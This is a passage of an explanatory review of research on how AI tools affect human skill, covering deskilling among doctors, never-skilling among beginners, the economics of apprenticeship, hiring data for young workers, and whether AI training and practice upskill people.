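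The decline was also larger among the five women doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's fall was small enough to be chance. People who have had an unusually good few months tend to fall back afterwards, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened at the centres that started with the highest rates.

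In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the fall as "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for growths can attend to other things, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else. In a reply alongside the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

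No trial has yet confirmed the Polish study's result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as more reassuring. In June 2026 Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more studies were needed and that there was no established remedy for deskilling. The Polish result justifies those studies, but six percentage points is not a reliable estimate of how much skill a doctor loses by using AI.

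### Giving up sooner

Experiments with random assignment avoid the problem of changing patients, but so far most have used easier tasks and people with less at stake. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults from an online research platform, who did school exercises rather than their own jobs.

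In the first experiment, all participants got 15 fraction problems. About half could ask an AI assistant for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning and had to solve the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay. The second experiment added a short test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, without earlier AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without earlier AI |
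|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold with the AI's answers. To fix this, they chose participants for the second experiment based on the initial test. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

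People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the result has more to do with effort or practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can solve. The AI group's skipping of problems supports the idea that they gave up sooner. However, the comparison group had just solved a series of problems alone, and some of its lead may come from that practice.

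In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, practically the same as the comparison group, who had worked without AI. This doesn't show that hints are safe, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The few who did not use it at all solved 89%, well above the comparison group, even though neither group had used AI. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

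The experiments tested people within minutes of losing the assistant, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts for an hour or accumulates over years. Participants also had little to lose by skipping, whereas a doctor or an accountant with a professional licence at stake has better reasons to keep trying.

### Cancer specialists after a year with AI

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of the introduction of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital group with five sites. A plan has to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy tissue around it, and the tool produced a first draft. The researchers interviewed and observed 42 doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans), and held workshops with them.

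With the AI tool, planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better, but some dosimetrists explored fewer alternatives. One who had normally made three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. Experienced doctors tended to ignore the tool in unusual cases, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even then. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan.

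By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers then asked a couple of them to make a plan without the tool, and both took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this demonstrable deskilling, which is too strong, because it was an informal workshop exercise and nobody had timed the same people on the same kind of plan a year before. Their observations of people at work are more convincing, because observers can see directly that dosimetrists make fewer plans by hand, and so get less practice.

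When participants worried during the year that they were relying on the tool too much, the researchers also added a display of what colleagues had done in similar cases and why. Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI helped them to question it. Because the tool changed, the study can't show how they would have fared with the original version for the full year.

A few participants found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the tool's plan before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether these participants kept their skills better than the others.

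## How beginners can fail to acquire skills

The dosimetrist who makes one plan a week by hand is protecting an ability that took years to build. Someone who joins the department after the AI tool arrives may never build it, which is called never-skilling. Medical educators also worry about mis-skilling, in which learners pick up a wrong method or faulty judgement from the AI tool.

### Why never-skilling is hard to notice

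Unlike people who lose a skill, beginners who never had it have no earlier level to return to and no earlier results to compare with. A veteran adjuster can notice the decline when a claim that once took twenty minutes takes an hour, but a trainee who has always had the system's draft doesn't know how long the claim should take.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines learning as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of using AI. When an expert loses skill, the difference is negative. For a never-skilled beginner, it may be zero, or positive but much smaller than it would have been without AI. Detecting that shortfall requires comparing the beginner with similar beginners who learned without the tool. Employers mostly look at Y, the work a person produces with AI, which the tool improves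 directly.

Supervised tests can reveal gaps in skill that don't show in finished work. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI can easily solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell under supervision.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, mentions a second-year hospital doctor whose AI-written patient note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. Asking beginners how they are doing is not a reliable way to find such gaps. In a 2019 study cited in the paper, 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and at least 95% of them overestimated how well they had done.

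There is less evidence on mis-skilling. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than they would have with no explanation. Their confidence also stopped matching their accuracy. Wrong explanations can mislead learners while they are using them, but this counts as mis-skilling only if the learners keep making the mistake with later patients, once the explanation is gone.

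### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

The best-known workplace experiment on never-skilling was done for the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. It helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it fetches records. Programmers often learn a new library on the job by trying to build something with it.

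The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small features. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

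The AI group was about two minutes faster, at 23 minutes against 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But this is weak evidence that the assistant saved no time, because the time limit cut short the slowest times only in the group without it. Four people in that group failed to finish the second feature, while everyone with the assistant finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python. Shen and Tamkin then added Python hints for the main trial.

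The researchers think people learned more without AI because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Some of these errors are specific to Trio. For example, one warning appears when a programmer starts an operation but forgets to make the program wait for its result, and it is hard to clear without understanding how Trio works. The gap in quiz scores between the two groups was also widest on the debugging questions. The explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't vary the number of errors separately. It fits older research on what psychologists call desirable difficulties, which are conditions that make practice feel harder and learning last longer.

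### How the programmers used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
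| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Weighted by size, the three groups that asked for explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without the assistant, while the other three averaged about 33%. Half of the AI group therefore accounted for the whole deficit. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, which suggests that effort helps only if it goes into understanding the code.

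These groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with fractions, so those who asked for explanations may already have been stronger programmers. To show that a way of using AI preserves learning, researchers would need to assign people to it at random.

### What an hour cannot show

Skills take months or years to form, but participants took this quiz within minutes of finishing the task. A developer who uses Trio every week might catch up, with or without AI. Participants received a flat $150, were told to work fast and had no reason to expect to need Trio again. A new employee who must maintain the code next month has more reason to understand it.

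The trial's participants weren't beginners in the ordinary sense either. Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", but only four of the 52 had fewer than four years of coding experience. They could read the assistant's code because they already knew how to program. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who learn to program with an assistant from the first day, who arguably have more skills they could fail to acquire.

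The tool was also a 2024 model used through a chat window. Newer coding agents write, run and repair whole programs, so their users may see hardly any errors. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to harm learning more. That seems likely for people who use them to avoid thinking, but an agent that finishes the routine parts could also leave more time for asking questions.

Other studies have tested people after longer delays. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI and took a quiz immediately and again 48 hours later. Those who had worked without AI did better both times. On the second quiz, 65% of them could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 45% of the AI group, and 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line. People naturally remember what they typed themselves, and on one task the students without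 AI worked for nearly twice as long, so some of their advantage may come from extra time. Fan reports a study by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish school

The largest experiment assigned the design of an AI tool at random to test whether the design matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, others used the same model with added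 instructions to give hints and not solutions, and a third group practised without AI. All the pupils then took an exam unaided.

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the exam. Pupils who used the AI tutor solved 127% more practice problems and scored about the same on the exam as pupils without AI.

The tutor seems to have prevented most or all of the harm, though Bastani and colleagues' failure to detect a deficit doesn't show there was none. More surprisingly, the pupils' greater success in practice didn't raise their exam scores, perhaps because the hints did part of the thinking for them. A manager who judged trainees by their assisted work would have ranked the tutor's pupils far ahead of the rest and the chatbot's pupils second, even though neither group did better on the exam than pupils who practised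 without AI.

The pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

Using AI doesn't always harm learning. Fan describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took part and access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Fan concludes from all these trials that no one can yet say whether AI is eroding learning across the population, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use contain no tests of unaided skill. This caution is fair, and it also applies to claims that AI improves learning.

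### Junior recruiters

There is less evidence from workplaces, where beginners use AI for months. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI between September and December 2025. The recruiters used the tools to help define job qualifications, write interview scoring guides and summarise what candidates had said. They believed they still made the decisions, but AI had already shaped most of the information they relied on. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

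Surati and colleagues conclude that recruiters are losing skill, and that the problem is particularly severe among juniors. For juniors, "never-skilling" is probably a better word than "deskilling". An experienced recruiter who stops writing interview questions has already written hundreds, whereas a first-year recruiter may not have learned which questions reveal anything about a candidate.

These are people's impressions, and nobody tested the recruiters' skills. Only two of the 16 who reported their years of experience had less than four, so the finding about juniors is based partly on a few people and on what seniors think of juniors.

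### How juniors used to pay for their training

The trainees in these studies at least had somewhere to learn. To learn at work, a beginner needs an employer willing to train them, and AI may give employers less reason to do so.

Professional firms have long used routine work to cover the cost of teaching general skills that juniors could take to a competitor. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts. The associate learns from this work and in effect pays for the training by accepting a lower salary than the work would justify. AI can now review many of these contracts.

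*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain mathematically. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026) explains, the juniors in the model have no money for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so they can only pay by working for less than the value of what they produce. The firm spreads the teaching out because a junior who already knew everything would have no reason to stay.

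In a simplified example with invented figures, a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year. A trainee works unpaid until the training ends, but can leave at any time and earn whatever they can produce by then. Both sides discount future money at 20% a year. To persuade the trainee to stay, the firm must teach enough for the trainee's output to grow by 20% a year, and it has no reason to teach any faster.

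This growth exactly offsets the discounting, so every year of the trainee's work is worth the same to the firm in today's money. The firm's total gain is the trainee's starting output multiplied by the number of years. But longer training means a lower starting output, because output has to grow 20% a year to end at $300,000. If F is the final output, r the discount rate and T the length of training, the gain is T × F × e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The gain is largest when T = 1/r, which is five years here. The trainee then starts at F/e, or about $110,000, and the firm gains five times that, about $552,000.

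Now suppose AI does, at no cost, everything that a person producing less than $200,000 could do. A trainee below that level is of no use to the firm, so the firm has to teach them that much up front for nothing in return. It can charge only for the knowledge that raises their output from $200,000 to $300,000. That takes two years, and the firm's gain falls to $405,000. AI can also make the fully trained lawyer more productive, which raises the firm's gain.

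| Output of a trained lawyer | Level that AI reaches alone | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | No AI | – | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 2 years | $405,000 |
| $300,000 | $280,000 | 1.07 | 4 months | $97,000 |
| $450,000 | $200,000 | 2.25 | 4 years | $811,000 |
| $600,000 | $200,000 | 3 | 5 years | $1,104,000 |

Garicano and Rayo's expertise leverage ratio compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, AI doesn't interfere with the best training plan, and training is at least as profitable as before. Below e, training gets shorter and the firm has less knowledge to sell. As the ratio approaches 1, the firm's gain approaches zero and eventually no longer covers the cost of recruiting and supervising anyone.

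Apprenticeships can continue when the ratio is below e, as the fourth row shows. The training is shorter than before AI, but the firm gains more from it. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company could track its own ratio, which sounds difficult, since few firms know what their AI would produce without any staff. The exact threshold also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that trainees can take all their knowledge to another employer. Some of what juniors learn is useful only at their present firm, which gives the firm another reason to train them.

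A bigger problem for the optimistic rows is that, in this version, the firm can hand over the basic knowledge at once. If people learn the basics largely by doing routine work, as Shen and Tamkin's results suggest, a firm can't skip that stage and start its associates on harder cases. The associates might then never reach the output in the first column, however profitable it would be to train them.

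### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

If the bargain is breaking down, we would expect employers to be hiring fewer young people in the occupations that AI affects most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure and tracked employment by age.

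Between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still growing. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

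The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from young workers leaving or losing these jobs at a much higher rate. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves, employment is flat or rising. This fits the explanation that AI has taken over the routine work that justified hiring juniors. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), which updates the figures monthly, shows the opposite pattern for home health aides. AI can do little of their work, and the youngest aides have had the largest employment gains.

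Interest rates also rose in these years, technology firms cut back, and remote work changed where companies hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so they are a poor explanation for its recent growth.

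Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education. Many exposed jobs are graduate jobs, so anything that hurt young graduates in general would look much like an effect of AI. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what they learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. The payroll data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

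There are other reasons for caution. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, though the exposed occupations were back to roughly their earlier position by November 2022. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, most of them fairly large, so it misses new companies, which may hire differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them.

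Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable change in unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree and no further study. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of earlier years. It didn't spike or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that graduates had more trouble in occupations that allow remote work, which gives that rival explanation some support.

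Both results could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, yet leaves one fewer young programmer on the payrolls. Unemployment is therefore a poor measure of never-skilling, because that graduate has a job but isn't learning to program at work.

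## Upskilling: becoming better at the work one already does

A graduate who gets a programming job still has to become good at it, and experienced colleagues have to keep up as the work changes. Employers use the word "upskilling" for most of what they do about this. It can mean that people produce more with an AI tool, that they have learned to operate the tool and check its output, or that they know their field better. Someone can improve greatly in one of these ways and not at all in the others.

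### How to tell what someone has learned

Suppose the claims handler at the invented insurance company settled four complex claims a day when the AI system could not yet draft them, and settles six a day a year later. Output has risen by half, which is good for the company. But the system may account for the whole increase, and a new handler might also settle six a day.

To find out whether the handler knows more about claims, the manager could switch the system off, have the handler settle a few, and compare the speed and quality with the handler's work a year ago. The test should include some claims that would have been too hard for the handler then, such as a fire that began in a neighbour's flat. Someone already good at ordinary claims has little room to improve on them, so testing only those could miss a real gain.

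The handler's checking needs its own test. The manager could plant mistakes in some of the system's drafts and count how many the handler catches. The manager could also count the correct drafts that the handler rejects, because a handler who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

People's results while using an AI tool are a poor substitute for testing them without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask AI for help. Predictions based on their results with help overestimated how well they then did alone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves while help was available gained more ability. Work samples have a similar weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that a portfolio or practice history doesn't record whether the learner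 practised or had AI do the work, and examines tests that prohibit AI as a way to find out.

### A support desk with an AI assistant

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-support agents at a large American software company. The version published in 2025 covers 5,172 agents. The original working paper covered 5,179, and people still quote its slightly different results. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered small-business owners' questions, often about payroll or tax, in chats of about 40 minutes.

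The AI assistant read each chat, suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent could ignore it. Its developer had adapted a GPT language model using past chats, with those from the company's best agents marked. Most agents who got the assistant received it between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT's release, so it was much weaker than the tools of 2026.

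With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. The best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Newcomers who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, which took agents without it eight to ten months. Managers decided who got access first, but the gains were similar for 22 agents picked at random for a pilot. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customer ratings rose most for the weakest fifth of agents and fell for the strongest.

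All these results are for agents working with the assistant on. Occasionally it broke down for a few minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to test whether agents had learned anything lasting. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning. Those who mostly ignored them did no better during outages than before they had the assistant.

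A good question to ask a confused customer works again in other chats, whereas the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the experiment in which people who asked AI for answers to fraction problems did badly without it. The agents also saw at once how customers reacted. Before the assistant, their coaching was a short weekly session with a manager, who often pointed out weak figures without suggesting what to do differently.

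The outage evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers knew how long each of these chats took but not whether it solved the problem, so a shorter chat may not have been a better one. The time saved also looked larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%). Losing the assistant is unlikely to make agents faster, so the outages probably coincided with different kinds of chat, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the NBER, an American network of economists, concludes that the assistant helped agents learn and retain answers. That is the most likely explanation, but an outage of a few hours doesn't show what agents would remember after a month without the assistant.

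The assistant saved the most time, about 15%, on problems that an agent had rarely met, compared with 10% on the most familiar ones. An agent who starts to handle unusual cases may therefore look more expert while relying more on the tool.

The best agents presumably gained so little because the assistant's suggestions were based on their own methods. They still followed these suggestions more and more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the top agents may stop working out better replies themselves, which would also leave future versions of the assistant with less to learn from.

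### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go can study programs stronger than any human. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other programs of that strength followed in 2017. Players can't consult a program during an official game, so their moves show what they have learned.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a strong Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared this with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

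The players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence that did not appear in their records of earlier games. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the difference to about 0.10 points.

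Players could have made some of this improvement by memorising the programs' openings, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. They found it in the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games had reached a position with no precedent, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the improvement. However, the analysis stops at the 60th move, because players seem to learn from AI mostly in the early part of the game. It also has no comparison group of professionals who never studied with AI.

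People may not learn from a stronger machine just by seeing what it does. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, seeing the programs' moves brought little improvement, while seeing their reasoning did seem to help. An insurance adjuster might likewise learn more from a draft that shows which policy clause and which photograph led to the decision. Go is a favourable case, however, because professionals study for a living, can use a program to check how good any move is, and compete without it. Few offices offer any of these conditions.

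### Practising with AI, then working alone

Some recent trials have tried to recreate that arrangement for ordinary work, with AI as a practice partner. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, recruited 94 people with under a year of counselling experience. Each had a written conversation with a patient simulated by a language model, practised for 20 minutes with a second, then talked to a third without help. During practice, half could also get comments from an AI system on the replies they had already sent. It pointed out missed chances to show empathy, for example, and suggested a different wording with a reason.

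Counsellors who got comments became better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, by about a third of a standard deviation. Those who only practised made no such gain, and their empathy fell by half a standard deviation. Louie and colleagues suggest that trainees picked up whatever the simulated patients reacted to. The patients resisted unwanted advice, so the counsellors gave less of it. But the patients responded much the same to warm and cold replies, so practice alone could wrongly teach counsellors that warmth matters little.

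The final conversation took place minutes after the practice, with another simulated patient, and a moderately accurate program scored it. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show how this practice compares with ordinary role-play and supervision. It still gives some reason to prefer comments after an attempt to suggestions before one, since the counsellors had to compose every reply themselves.

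A similar system called SOPHIE lets clinicians practise talking to patients about serious illness. An earlier randomised trial by its developers found that such practice could improve these conversations. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), participants scored higher in their second simulated conversation than in their first, but the study had no comparison group, so they may simply have got used to the program. Other trials measure only participants' opinions, which don't show whether they became better at their work. Therapy students in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) rated their practice 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they got AI feedback and reflected on particular replies.

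People can also learn from a tool that simply helps with the work, but much less than their results with the tool suggest. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem in a reply to an imaginary boss. An AI assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among the less educated participants and by 0.83 among the more educated. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, about a seventh of the original gain, while more educated users had no significant advantage.

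That small gain is still better than the losses in the experiments on fractions and on a new programming library. But the questions came immediately after the task and concerned the same problem, so they tested understanding of one case rather than skill at the next one. Participants who used the assistant heavily did well on the task whether or not they made an effort themselves, but they did much better on the questions only if they had. Participants again chose how hard to work, so effort may not be the cause.

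### What AI literacy courses teach

Many employers offer courses in AI literacy, which are quicker than learning through practice. These courses typically cover what AI systems can and can't do, how to write instructions (prompts) for them, and how to judge the results. Trials suggest some benefit from these courses but don't show that they are sufficient upskilling for AI. Employers often treat them as sufficient, partly because they are cheap and the same course suits everyone.

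*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports one of two trials in which doctors in Pakistan took part after AI training. Its 58 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% for their reasoning, and those without it scored 42.6%. The researchers conclude that AI education is critical, but all the doctors had received it, so the difference measures the effect of the model rather than the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, which suggests that trained doctors ignored or overrode much useful advice.

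*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors trained to use AI notice when its advice is wrong. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations. After adjustment, the doctors given flawed advice scored 14 points lower than the others. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The course clearly did not make these doctors reliable checkers of AI output, but without a group of untrained doctors, the trial can't show whether it helped at all.

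Prompt training can coincide with worse results. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants using GPT-4 worked faster and better on most tasks. The researchers also set a business case chosen to be beyond the model, which handled the figures correctly but missed a vital point in the interview notes. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the case right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received an overview of prompt writing. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains". The overview may have made consultants more confident in the model, but these figures don't prove that this was the reason.

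Some training improves the work people do with AI. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using the same AI tool among 388 employees of a large retailer. Training that presented AI as a partner in thinking was associated with better documents, though the gain was among the best ones. A fixed procedure for using the tool in pairs was associated with worse documents and far fewer of them. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarises a field experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning with 515 startups, in which firms gained when their teams learned where to reorganise work around AI. Finding those places takes knowledge of the business as well as the tool.

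Researchers measure AI literacy in such different ways that it is also hard to say what a course has taught. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees from the US Navy and community colleges improved on the quizzes that followed each unit but not on general tests of AI literacy. Participants in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) scored higher on a literacy scale after an exercise in which they played the part of a language model in training. They scored no higher on the items about recognising and resisting persuasion by AI, which the study set out to examine. Knowing more about AI may not help people judge their own performance either. *SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026) cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people with higher AI literacy assessed themselves less accurately.

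Larger trials are planned, but they may not show whether AI training helps people do more without AI. For example, *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered trial that will give about 10,000 employees of a large European bank training sessions, reminder emails, both or neither. It will measure whether they start using AI, keep using it and use it well.

### Why checking takes knowledge of the field

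A course can teach an adjuster that language models sometimes make things up, but the adjuster needs to know the policies to find the errors in a particular draft. For example, an adjuster has to know that a clause is meant for commercial premises to notice that a draft wrongly uses it for a family's garage.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much experience matters. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

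| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed too similarly for a hospital to tell them apart. Their skill mattered when the suggestions were wrong, and catching such errors is the main reason to have a person check. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images with wrong suggestions, so knowledge is necessary for checking but far from sufficient.

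*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for expertise when it compared tutors with lay people on teaching decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. The difference was no longer significant when the AI also gave written reasons. A plausible explanation may persuade people to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have doubted. This risk has to be weighed against the benefit that Go players seem to get from seeing a program's reasoning, because KataGo's reasoning is usually sound, whereas a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

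In an experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Idan, 2026), people studied a technical subject on their own, with or without a language model. Using the model improved results on average. Skill at questioning the model and at filtering and verifying its output predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. This is a good argument for teaching people to use AI well. But participants were learning a subject, not overseeing decisions in one they were responsible for, and someone who can verify an answer about a subject presumably already understands part of it.

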